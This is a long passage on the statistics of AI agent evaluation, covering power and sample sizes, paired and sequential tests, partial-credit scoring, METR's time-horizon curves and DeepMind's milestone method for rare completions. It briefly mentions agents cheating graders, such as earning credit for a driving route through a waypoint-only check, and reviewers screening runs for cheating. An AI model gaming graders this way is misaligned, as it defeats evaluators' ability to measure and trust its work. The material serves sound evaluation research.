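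Such complete overlap would be surprising, because even two runs of the same model can differ. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 hard mathematics problems, one through OpenAI's web app and one on Epoch's scaffold. Each run solved six problems, and together they solved eight, so each missed two that the other solved. If Grok 4.5 were this inconsistent, it would probably have missed at least one of the seven tasks even if it could do all of them.

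If the true rates equal the observed ones, 28.3% and 15.2%, an unpaired comparison needs 156 runs per model for 80% power. At the costs that Li and colleagues list for Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, these runs would total about $5,000. But the true gap may well be smaller than the observed one, since Grok 4.5 stands out because it had the best result, and a smaller gap would need more runs.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, uses the same kind of calculation on two public leaderboards to judge whether a benchmark is large enough for the gaps it displays. The calculation doesn't show whether any particular gap is real. In 11 of 40 comparisons between models on four question sets, the gap was too small for the size of the set. These 11 included all seven gaps of two percentage points or less. One of those sets had 10,042 questions.

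### Six of ten against three of ten

AISI reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on the simulated network The Last Ones, while GPT-5.5 and the earlier version of Mythos Preview each succeeded in 3 of 10. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.37 for the newer version against either of the others. A normal test gives 0.18, which is too low for ten runs per model.

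Accounts differ on how many times GPT-5.5 succeeded. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives 2 of 10, and comparing that with the 6 of 10 gives a p-value of 0.17. A difference of one success therefore changes the p-value considerably, though the gap isn't significant with either count. If one model succeeds three times in ten, another must succeed nine times for the gap to be significant.

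If the true rates were 60% and 30%, an evaluator would need 42 runs per model for 80% power. Pairing cannot reduce this number, because there is only one task and repeated runs on it are independent.

About ten runs are enough when the difference is extreme. On the Zero Energy network, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in none of its own. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had made only two runs, the exact p-value would be 0.01.

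### Two solved problems against none

FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark that Epoch AI released in September 2026, tests whether AI systems can solve open problems in mathematics. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who keeps a catalogue of the hundreds of problems Paul Erdős posed, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and whose solutions would each merit a paper in a high-level journal. An agent has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs.

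In Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, five models each made one attempt at every conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two. It disproved a conjecture about graphs for $218 in 15 hours and proved one about prime factors for $247 in 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) adds that every unsuccessful attempt ran out of budget.

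GPT-6 Astra's runs had a larger budget than Epoch intended. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so the software used GPT-5.6 Sol's, which were about half as high. Attempts that reached the apparent limit of $300 actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and counted only solutions that cost $300 or less, which excluded a third solution at $405. They acknowledge that this doesn't fully correct the error. When the agent had spent $300, its budget tool still showed about $140 remaining, and it might have worked differently if it had seen the true figure.

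On the counts alone, an agent that solved two of the 68 conjectures is not significantly different from one that solved none. Fisher's test and the paired test both give a p-value of about 0.50. For the paired test, this is because two equally good agents would have a 50% chance of both solutions coming from the same agent. An agent would have to solve six conjectures to differ significantly from one that solved none.

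Comparing GPT-6 Astra with the four other models combined makes the evidence look stronger. If all five models were equally good and each solution were equally likely to come from any of them, the chance that both came from GPT-6 Astra would be $(1/5)^2$, or 0.04. That figure is fair if someone predicted before the runs that GPT-6 Astra would do best. If they picked it out afterwards, the relevant figure is the chance that both solutions came from the same model, whichever it was, which is 0.20.

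Epoch also made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, some with larger budgets and different agent settings. These are the results for each problem, including the benchmark run:

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

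GPT-6 Astra solved two problems in the benchmark run, 74 and 126. It solved them again in all eight further attempts, each time for less than $300, so its score of two was not due to luck on those two problems. Success depended heavily on the problem, with 14 successes in 20 attempts on five problems and none in 172 attempts on 56 others. Repeating the whole set more times would therefore do little to help predict how it would perform on new problems of this kind.

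A few repeated runs on a single problem can be enough to separate two models. Comparing GPT-6 Astra's six successes on problem 74 with one failed attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol gives an exact p-value of 0.14, and a second failure by Sol would lower it to 0.04. The result would apply only to problem 74, which is of interest because GPT-6 Astra solved it. A stricter test would use new runs of both models with the same budget and settings, since conditions varied among the six successful attempts.

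### Existence claims and rate claims

One verified solution proves that GPT-6 Astra can solve an open problem of this kind with the given tools and budget. This existence claim holds no matter how many other attempts failed. A rate claim, such as how often the model succeeds or whether it succeeds more often than another model, requires a count of all the attempts. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* uses the term "existence proof" for earlier results in which AI systems contributed to research mathematics.

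Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about those earlier results: "Successes are announced and failures are not." They call such announcements a numerator without a denominator. Their own extra attempts illustrate the problem, since someone who heard only that GPT-6 Astra had solved five famous problems would not learn that the attempts cost over $220,000 or that its score under the standard limit was 3%.

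A claim that an agent can complete a task at all is only as reliable as the grader. Suppose a grader wrongly passes 1% of failed runs. For an agent with a true completion rate of 2%, about a third of the recorded completions would be false, and a single recorded completion would prove very little. Epoch therefore uses Lean, and a separate program, running where the agent cannot alter it, checks that the submission proves exactly the stated conjecture. The main remaining risk is that a conjecture was mistranslated into Lean. An AI system wrote the Lean statements for 18 of the 68 conjectures. Bloom reviewed them, and Epoch was still looking for further expert review when it announced the benchmark.

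Failing to solve any problems is much weaker evidence about a model's ability than solving one. A model that solves none of 68 problems could still have a success rate of up to 4.3% on problems of this kind (the one-sided upper limit), which is higher than GPT-6 Astra's observed 2.9%. There is therefore good evidence that GPT-6 Astra can solve some of these problems, but not that the other four models can't.

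AISI's report on its simulated networks contains a similar pair of claims. The newer Mythos Preview completed a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so. This shows that the model can complete it. But if an earlier model had failed all ten of its attempts, the p-value for the difference in completion rates would be 0.21.

A claim that an agent has solved at least one problem stays true, but the solve rate on a fixed set of problems can become harder to interpret over time. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. Future models may learn these solutions in training. Epoch can remove the affected problems and compare all models on the rest, but removing all 17 would leave only 51. Those would probably be the hardest,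 so the base rate would be lower too.

### Distortions that more runs do not cure

More runs reduce the effect of chance, but they don't remove bias. Li and colleagues tuned the Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench tasks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and then included that model in the results, where it completed three tasks. This may have biased the comparison. As an extreme case, suppose two models can each do half of the candidate tasks, and their successes are unrelated. If the developers drop every task that one model can do, its completion rate falls to zero and the other model's stays at 50%. The actual tuning was milder, and it's unclear whether it hurt DeepSeek-V4-Pro overall, by making tasks harder when the model found them easy, or helped it, by making tasks easier when it got nowhere. Calibrating the tasks on a model outside the comparison would avoid the direct bias, although models similar to the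 calibration model could still gain or lose.

A clock limit also rewards speed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their rankings partly reflect how much a model can achieve in a fixed time. GLM 5.1 averaged 120 rounds of command and response in 92.6 minutes, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 321 in 83.6 minutes. GLM 5.1 may reason for longer between commands, or its provider's servers may be slower. Slow servers are a reason to rank a model lower when choosing a service, but not when studying the model's ability.

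The agents' scaffolds may also differ. Li and colleagues ran GPT-5.3 Codex in OpenAI's own Codex software and the other 16 models in Terminus 2, though their conclusion describes a shared Terminus 2 agent. More runs of GPT-5.3 Codex would not separate the model's effect on its score from the software's.

Picking the best of many models creates an apparent leader even when all are equally good. Suppose 17 models all have a true completion rate of 2%, and each runs independently on 46 tasks. The chance that at least one completes three or more tasks is 68%, so the top score will usually be more than three times the true rate. The Bonferroni correction for multiple comparisons divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. There are 136 possible pairs among 17 models, and keeping 80% power for each pair after this correction takes about 2.5 times as many runs. The correction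 limits false claims of a difference, but it doesn't lower the leader's inflated score. To get a score without that inflation, an evaluator needs new runs of the leader.

Low power also exaggerates whichever differences reach significance. With true rates of 2% and 4% and 46 runs per agent, the smallest significant result is six completions against none, an observed gap of 13 percentage points when the real gap is two. Anyone who reports only the significant gaps from such small comparisons will therefore overstate them at least sixfold, and occasionally get the direction wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to evaluating agents, cites *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* on this exaggeration and recommends a power analysis before the runs begin.

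### Pairing

Running both agents on the same tasks costs nothing extra and can reduce the number of tasks needed. If only the better agent completes a share $b'$ of tasks and only the other agent completes a share $c'$, the number of tasks for 80% power is approximately

$$N = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(b'+c'-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

For rates of 4% and 2%, the evaluator needs about 1,140 tasks if the agents' successes are unrelated, 777 if the better agent completes half of the tasks the weaker one does, and 385 if it completes all of them. Pairing can reduce the number of runs by up to two-thirds, but even the best case requires more than eight times as many tasks as Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench has.

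On real leaderboards, where models answer most questions correctly, Kotawala found that the median comparison needed 2.15 times fewer questions with pairing. Kotawala also warns that several standard calculators return a sample size based on the variance of one model, so users who take the common shortcut of multiplying it by one minus the correlation between the models get only half the number they need. In simulations with 500 questions, the exact test had a median power of 76%, where the formula predicted 80%. An evaluator who plans to use the exact test would therefore need some more runs than the formula gives.

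### More tasks or more repeats

Miller gives a formula that includes repeated runs. If each agent makes $K$ runs on every task, the number of tasks is

$$N = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K + \sigma_B^2/K\right)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\omega^2$ measures how much the difference between the agents' success probabilities varies from task to task, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure the chance variation between runs of each agent on the same task. As with a single agent, repeating runs reduces only the chance variation.

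In Miller's example with 198 questions, raising $K$ from 1 to 10 lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives the same figures, but they seem to contain a small error. Miller assumes that each model's success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and have a correlation of 0.5 between models. These assumptions give $\omega^2 = 1/12$, but Miller uses $1/9$. The corrected figures are 12.9 and 6.8 points, so repeated runs help slightly more than the example suggests.

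Repeated runs are less useful for agents with completion rates of 2% and 4%. Suppose that differences between tasks account for 60% of the variance in each agent's results, and that the two agents' success probabilities have a correlation of 0.5. The comparison then needs about 815 tasks with one run per task, or about 450 tasks with five runs each, which is 2,250 runs per agent. Even with unlimited repeats, it would need 360 tasks. Adding new tasks is more useful than repeating runs here too.

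Tasks are expensive to write, and some evaluators only want to know which agent does better on the tasks they already have. For them, $\omega^2$ drops out of the calculation. Under the same assumptions, ten runs per task on the 46 tasks of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench would be enough to distinguish a 2% completion rate from a 4% one, at a cost of about $9,900 for both agents.

### Easier tasks

Comparing agents on easier tasks takes fewer runs, but the reduction may be smaller than the table of sample sizes suggests. The table gives 23 runs per agent for telling 40% from 80%, but an agent that doubles a rate of 2% won't necessarily double a rate of 40%. A more cautious assumption is that the better agent has the same advantage in odds, the ratio of successes to failures. The odds at 4% are about twice those at 2%, and doubling the odds at 40% gives a rate of about 58%. Telling 40% from 58%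 takes about 125 runs per agent, about a ninth of the 1,140 needed to tell 2% from 4%.

Tasks that are too easy are also poor for comparing agents, because completion rates of 96% and 98% are as hard to tell apart as 2% and 4%. The most useful tasks are those that the agents complete about half the time. Evaluators can get such tasks by shortening hard ones or allowing more time, but either change affects what the comparison measures. An agent that does better on one-hour tasks may not do better on ten-hour tasks, where it has to keep track of much more. Evaluators can also get more information from hard tasks by giving partial credit.

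### Stopping rules fixed in advance

Evaluators can also save runs by stopping as soon as the answer is clear, but they have to choose the stopping rule before they start. An evaluator who tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, will find a significant difference between two equally good agents about 14% of the time.

The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, avoids this. After each result, the evaluator updates the ratio of the data's probability under one hypothesis to its probability under the other. The runs stop when the ratio rises to $(1-\beta)/\alpha$ or falls to $\beta/(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the permitted error rates.

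*AgentAssay* (2026) uses this sequential test to check whether an agent's success rate has dropped from 90% to 80% after a change. A test with a fixed number of runs needs about 109. *AgentAssay* gives an expected 52 runs for the sequential test if the rate is still 90%, and 34 if it has dropped. The figure of 34 looks too low. Error rates of 5% and 10% reproduce the fixed test's 109 runs, and with these rates Wald's approximation gives about 54 runs for the sequential test in both cases, half the fixed number.

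The saving is similar when completions are rare. To compare two agents, an evaluator can run both on each new task and apply Wald's test only to the tasks that exactly one of them completes. If the agents complete 2% and 4% of tasks and their successes are independent, exactly one succeeds on 5.8% of tasks, and it is the better agent in 67% of those cases. With the same error rates as the fixed comparison, the test takes an average of about 700 runs per agent if the difference is real and 400 if both agents complete 3% of tasks, while the fixed comparison takes 1,140.

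These averages assume that the evaluator guessed the two rates correctly when setting up the test. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), which compares control programs for robots, develops tests for the more realistic case where neither rate is known. Some sequential methods stay valid however often the evaluator checks the results and whenever the runs stop, but they need stronger evidence. In Kotawala's analysis of a leaderboard with 12,032 questions, one such method multiplied the required number of questions by 2.15.

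Long runs reduce the benefit of stopping early. An evaluator who waits for each result before starting the next pair of 72-hour runs could need years, while one who starts hundreds at once commits the money before the first result arrives. A compromise is to run the pairs in moderate batches and decide, before the first run, the size of each batch and the threshold for stopping after it.

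## Partial credit and difficulty curves in place of completion counts

A completion count gives the same zero to a run that achieved nothing and a run that failed one final check. Evaluators can recover some of the lost information by scoring how much of the task each run completed. They can also set tasks of many lengths and estimate how the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

### Scores for part of a task

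On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, the reward for a run is the weighted average of its subtask scores. Suppose a task has four equally weighted subtasks. Agent A gets full marks on the first three and nothing on the last, for a reward of 0.75. Agent B gets half marks on all four, for a reward of 0.5. Weights are equal by default, but Li and colleagues give the final goal more weight when they think a task needs it. If the last subtask has a weight of 4 and the others 1, A's reward drops to 3/7, or 0.43, while B's stays at 0.5, though neither agent has completed the task under either set of weights.

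In the October results, 50 of the 782 runs passed and 241 scored below 0.05. The other 491 runs, or 62.8%, earned partial credit that a completion count does not show. They include 90 near-misses, which Li and colleagues define as runs with a reward of at least 0.75 but less than 0.95. Kimi K2.6 completed no tasks but had five near-misses, the best of which scored 0.94.

Li and colleagues argue that partial credit is necessary for ranking models on tasks this hard, because ten of their 17 models tie at zero when only full reward counts. Mean reward separates these ten, and it also orders some models differently than the pass rate does. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.74, where 1 would mean they were identical.

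### How well partial scores separate models

Some differences in mean reward are too small to trust. Among the models that completed one task, mean reward ranges from 0.27 for GPT-5.4 to 0.32 for GLM 5.2. The published distribution of rewards implies a standard deviation of about one third across runs. With 46 tasks, the difference between two models' means has a standard error of about 0.07 if their results are unrelated. A gap of 0.05 could easily be due to chance, and detecting a true gap of that size with 80% power would take about 700 tasks.

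Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20 both completed no tasks, but their mean rewards were 0.25 and 0.10. That gap is about two standard errors, so partial credit gives some evidence of a difference that completion counts don't show. Telling a 2% completion rate from a 4% one takes about 1,140 tasks per agent. Mean reward distinguishes the two agents with fewer tasks if their means differ by more than about 0.04.

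*OSWORLD 2.0* also gives partial credit, with an average of 27 checkpoints per task, but its main measure is completion. Its developers conclude that all strong agents make partial progress with little compute and differ mainly in how often they finish. GPT-5.5 earned 49.5% of the available credit and completed 13.0% of tasks, using about 37,000 output tokens per task. Claude Opus 4.7 earned 48.9% of the credit and completed 18.2% of tasks, using about 150,000.

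That comparison is weak evidence, because with 108 tasks a gap between 13.0% and 18.2% has a p-value of about 0.3. The strong agents' partial scores range from 41% to 54% and their completion rates from 8% to 20%, so the two ranges are almost equally wide in percentage points. The developers also describe the partial scores as a tight band compared with the completion rates, but this is true only of the ratios. The best agent completed about 2.5 times as many tasks as the weakest of these agents and earned 1.3 times as much credit.

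The results of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench nevertheless fit the developers' view that finishing tasks sets the best agents apart. Grok 4.5 has the highest mean reward, 0.51, but it completed 13 tasks and averaged about 0.33 on the other 33. GLM 5.2 averaged about 0.31 on the 45 tasks it didn't complete, so most of Grok 4.5's lead over GLM 5.2 comes from finishing tasks. The comparison is slightly unfair to Grok 4.5, since the tasks it failed are probably harder on average than those GLM 5.2 failed.

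### Partial progress and completion

A partial-credit score between 0 and 1 never varies more than a pass-or-fail score with the same mean, and it usually varies less. But low variance doesn't make it a measure of completion. An agent that does the first 60% of every task and then gets stuck has a mean score of 0.6, no variance and a completion rate of zero.

Subtasks with equal weights can also differ greatly in difficulty, and the last one may be the hardest, so a score of 0.6 doesn't mean that 60% of the work is done. Li and colleagues expect near-misses to reveal progress before pass rates do. This is plausible if the remaining checks are about as hard as those the agent has passed. If they are much harder, a model could improve for a long time without turning near-misses into completions.

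Near-misses also cluster by task. At least seven of the 90 come from the legal task on which seven models stopped with similar scores, so these near-misses reflect the task as much as the models.

Each checkpoint gives a grader another chance to award credit wrongly. *OSWORLD 2.0* gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the grader checks only the waypoints, an agent can earn credit for a driving route. The developers used human reviewers, automated tests and trial runs by agents to look for such loopholes, and they checked that partial credit corresponded to meaningful progress.

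Some tasks can't be usefully divided into parts. *InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) tested AI assistants that guide a simulated person through everyday tasks. In one category, the assistant has to warn the person before they make a mistake, such as leaving home with the fridge open. The average share of objectives met in that category was within about one percentage point of the pass rate for every model, so partial credit added almost no information.

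### METR's time horizon

Difficulty curves still score each task as pass or fail, but they get extra information from easier tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known version, METR's time horizon. Each task's length is the geometric mean of the times skilled people took to complete it, or a researcher's estimate if there was no successful human attempt.

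An agent then attempts each task several times, and METR marks every run as a success or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, such as the speed of a program, the pass mark represents human performance. For example, the pass mark on seven research-engineering tasks rated at eight hours is the average score people reached in seven to nine hours. Reviewers also check suspicious runs for cheating, and their findings can change an agent's time horizon.

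The next step is to fit a logistic curve for each agent. If a task takes people time $t$, the predicted probability of success is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% time horizon, since $p(h) = 1/2$, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls with length. The fit chooses the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed results most likely. Tasks from large families of similar tasks count for less. The 80% horizon follows from the same two numbers:

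$$h_{80} = h \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For the confidence interval, METR resamples task families, then tasks, then runs, and repeats the fit each time.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and $\beta = 0.86$. Its 80% horizon is 24 minutes, one fifth as long, in line with the four- to sixfold difference that Kwa and colleagues found. The curve also predicts that the agent will complete 14% of 16-hour tasks, even if the agent has never attempted one.

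A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and success on individual tasks can vary widely. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### What short tasks imply about long ones

Because one curve covers all task lengths, results on very short tasks affect the estimate for long ones. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows this with Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. When METR changed the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, the horizon fell to nine hours, even though the change only improved the model's results.

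A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so failures on those tasks make the fitted curve much shallower. This lowers the predicted success rate on easy tasks and raises it on hard ones. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, which shortened the 50% horizon and almost doubled the 80% horizon to more than two hours.

An error in METR's earlier fits had a similar effect. The software penalised large values of $\beta$, which made all the curves too shallow. Removing the penalty in March 2026 lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

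The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve in 2025. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work, measured in the time a person would need. This constant failure rate is called a constant hazard. Surviving a long task means surviving every minute of it, so the success rate halves with each additional $h$ of task length, much like the survival of radioactive atoms:

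$$p(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

The Weibull curve, a standard tool in survival analysis, generalises this by letting the hazard rise or fall as the task goes on:

$$p(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^{\kappa}}$$

The Weibull model is the constant-hazard model when $\kappa = 1$, and its hazard falls over time when $\kappa < 1$. The table compares the three curves for an agent with a two-hour horizon. The Weibull curve uses $\kappa = 0.70$, which gives it the same 80% horizon as the logistic curve.

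| Task length | Logistic | Weibull | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 80% | 80% | 87% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 23% | 16% | 6% |
| 16 hours | 14% | 5% | 0.4% |

The curves are close on short tasks but differ about 36-fold at 16 hours. When an evaluator estimates a low completion rate from results on easier tasks, the estimate therefore depends mainly on the choice of curve.

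METR's data are evidence against the simplest constant-hazard model, which implies that the 50% horizon is always 3.1 times the 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found ratios of four to six. Failures on very short tasks may explain part of the discrepancy. For Opus 4.6, ignoring those failures reduced the ratio from roughly ten to about four.

The GPT-5 results are harder to reconcile with a single hazard for all tasks. If every task near the horizon had a 50% chance of success in each run, an agent with six runs per task would succeed every time on only 1.6% of tasks, but GPT-5 did so on a third. Tasks of the same length must therefore differ in how hard they are for the agent.

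Ord's model could still hold within each task, with a different hazard for each. High-hazard tasks would account for most of the early failures, so the tasks that survived longer would mostly be low-hazard ones. The average hazard would therefore fall with length even though no single task's hazard did. A Weibull curve with $\kappa < 1$ can approximate this pattern.

The available tasks are not enough to determine which curve is right. METR compared several curves by leaving out a family of tasks, fitting each curve to the rest, and then predicting the results on the omitted family. The Weibull and ordinary logistic curves did about equally well. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information.

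Testing long tasks directly would help much more. If an agent attempted 20 different 16-hour tasks once each, the logistic curve in the table would predict about three completions and a 5% chance of none. Under constant hazard, the chance of none would be 92%.

### Readings above 16 hours

Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take people 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its published results and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite.

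With five tasks, the observed success rate is very weak evidence about long tasks in general. Even if an agent always completed three of them and always failed the other two, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of such tasks it can do would run from 15% to 95%. Extra runs on the same five tasks would not narrow it. A strong agent's horizon may also lie beyond the longest task.

The longest tasks also have uncertain lengths. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Tasks with the longest estimated lengths tend to rank there partly because they were overestimated, which inflates the longest horizons. One attempt to correct for this lowered the 50% horizons of the leading models by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large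 as 60%.

A few tasks can also change the estimate substantially. Opus 4.6's horizon falls from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes when METR removes the tasks with public descriptions and solutions. Nearly all of the difference comes from a handful of research-engineering tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, and its confidence intervals often range from half the estimate to double it.

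Trends are more reliable than individual horizons, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts every model's measured horizon in the same direction. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

METR wrote in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that it must build much longer tasks, because most of those used to estimate the original horizons took people eight hours or less. As of mid-August, its results page still carried the 16-hour warning, and the latest model in its update log was the one it had added in May.

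In the LessWrong discussion *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, one contributor expects the difficulty of building and timing tasks to grow exponentially. They add that most work that takes people more than 16 hours isn't self-contained, so longer tasks would also be less valid as tests. One possible substitute is to have AI judges estimate how long a task would take, instead of timing people.

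### Agents that never succeed

Fitting a difficulty curve requires both successes and failures. If an agent fails every task, an ordinary logistic regression has no finite best estimate, for the same reason that the mixed model for completion rates has none. A related problem, called separation, occurs when an agent completes every task below some length and none above it. The fit then keeps improving however steep the slope gets, and the horizon could be anywhere between the longest completed task and the shortest failed one.

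The Firth correction, named after the statistician David Firth, keeps the estimates finite. It adds a term to the log-likelihood $\ell(\theta)$, which measures how well the parameters $\theta$ fit the data:

$$\ell^*(\theta) = \ell(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2} \ln |I(\theta)|$$

The Fisher information matrix $I(\theta)$ describes how precisely the data can determine the parameters. Its determinant goes to zero as all the predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1, so the added term goes to minus infinity, which keeps the estimates from becoming extreme.

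For a single success rate with no length in the model, the correction amounts to adding half a success and half a failure:

$$\hat p = \frac{s + 1/2}{n + 1}$$

Twenty failures in 20 runs give an estimated success rate of 2.4%, and 46 failures in 46 runs give 1.1%. Because the agent never succeeded, these figures depend only on the correction and the number of runs. They should not replace the upper limit of a confidence interval.

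In October 2026, Wang and colleagues used Firth regression to fit curves of success against task length for eight models in six categories of task. Success declines with length in 45 of the 48 curves. Each category has only 20 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed none of the tasks in which the assistant guides a person step by step.

For their main result, Wang and colleagues instead averaged the eight models' outcomes on each task and fitted a straight line. The predicted success rate falls by 43 percentage points from the shortest to the longest tasks in a category, with a 95% interval of 29 to 58 points. Separation isn't a problem for a straight-line fit, though the line can predict rates below zero. The researchers call the result provisional because they had to reconstruct some task lengths from saved records.

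Task length was measured by the number of actions in a reference solution. Failed runs often continue to the limit, so counting the agents' own actions could make success appear to decline with task length even if task length had no effect.

The reference lengths run from 0 for the shortest task in each category to 1 for the longest. They can therefore show whether success declines as tasks in a category get longer, but not how many hours of work an agent can handle.

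### Scores in human hours

Partial credit and human time can also be combined. In its July 2026 note on measures of capability, METR describes a continuous time horizon, which is the time a person would need to reach the agent's score. Let $s_A(\bar x)$ be the agent's score with budget $\bar x$ and $s_H(x)$ the score that people reach after spending $x$. The human-equivalent time is

$$x_H = s_H^{-1}\bigl(s_A(\bar x)\bigr)$$

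Suppose the task is to speed up a program, and people typically make it twice as fast after two hours and four times as fast after eight. An agent makes it three times as fast. If passing requires the eight-hour human score, the agent fails. A continuous scale instead gives the time a person would need to reach the same speedup, which is five hours if human progress is steady between the two points. A second agent that achieves nothing would also fail, but its human-equivalent time would be zero.

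METR says this method is much more statistically efficient than the binary time horizon, but doesn't quantify the gain in its note. The method also avoids one objection to subtask scores, because the value of partial progress depends on how long people take to make it rather than on weights a designer chose. Rescaling the weights would change the agent's score and the human scores together.

The drawback of the continuous horizon is that it needs more human data. A binary horizon requires only one point on the curve of human score against time, while the continuous version requires enough of the curve to convert any score an agent might get into hours of human work. For a task that takes people 40 hours, evaluators would have to score people's work at several stages. Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench has the subtask scores but no such human curve, so a reward of 0.5 can't be converted into hours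 of work.

METR considers binary scoring reasonable when the full human curve is too hard to measure, or when human progress jumps from nothing to success. Mathematical proofs are often like this, since a mostly complete proof may be worth little without the missing step. The continuous measure also has no finite value when an agent scores higher than people can in the time they have.

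## Estimating rare completion from separately tested stages

Partial scores show how far an agent got, but a risk assessment may need the probability that it finishes the task, even when no full run succeeds. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed ways to estimate this probability in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). Their milestone method tests the stages of a task separately and multiplies the success rates. If the agent never gets past some stage, a human expert helps it, and the amount of help determines the estimate.

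### Multiplying stage rates

One of the tasks was to set up a Bitcoin wallet. The agent has to download the software, create a wallet and generate an address, in that order. The evaluator prepares a computer on which the earlier stages are already done and runs the agent from there, several times for each stage. If $M_i$ means that the agent has passed milestone $i$ of $n$, the estimate is

$$P(\text{success}) = P(M_1) \times P(M_2 \mid M_1) \times \dots \times P(M_n \mid M_{n-1})$$

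Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent passes each in 5 of 100 runs of that stage. The estimated completion rate is $0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.25\%$. At that rate, 100 full runs would have a 22% chance of including any completion, because about 95 of them would fail at the first milestone and provide no information about the second. The standard error is 0.16 percentage points for the milestone estimate and 0.50 points for the direct estimate from 100 full runs. Both methods use a similar amount of compute, since each stage is only part of the task. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, prove that the milestone estimate never has a higher variance than the direct estimate when both use the same number of samples.

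Phuong and colleagues also used the method when the agent passed no milestones. On a four-stage task called "Implement paper", Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten runs at every stage. With a uniform prior on each stage's success rate, the one-sided 97.5% Bayesian upper bound on the probability of completing the whole task was below one in 2,700. Forty failed runs of the full task would give an upper confidence limit of 8.8%, about 240 times as high.

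Most of this extra precision comes from assuming that the rates can be multiplied. With a uniform prior, ten failures and no successes give each stage an average success rate of 1/12, and multiplying four stages gives about one in 21,000. Eight such stages would give about one in 430 million, from only twice as many runs.

Time limits raise a further problem because all the stages have to fit within one limit. Suppose a task has three stages that each take an agent 40 minutes. If the evaluator allows 90 minutes per stage, the agent passes every stage and the estimated completion rate is 100%. But a full run takes two hours, so the agent always times out if the whole task has a 90-minute limit. Allowing 30 minutes per stage would correctly predict the timeout here, but it could fail an agent that is slow on one stage and fast enough on the others to finish in time. To estimate the completion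 rate, the evaluator has to record how long each stage takes and work out how often the total fits within the limit.

### Charging for an expert's help

Expert best-of-N is for stages that the agent cannot pass alone. Each time the agent has to act, the evaluator samples $N$ possible actions from the model and sorts them with the most probable first. An expert goes down the list and picks the first action that seems likely to make progress. Picking the $i$-th option costs $\log_2(i(i+1))$ bits of help, and the estimated probability of success is

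$$P(\text{success}) \approx \prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{i_j(i_j+1)}$$

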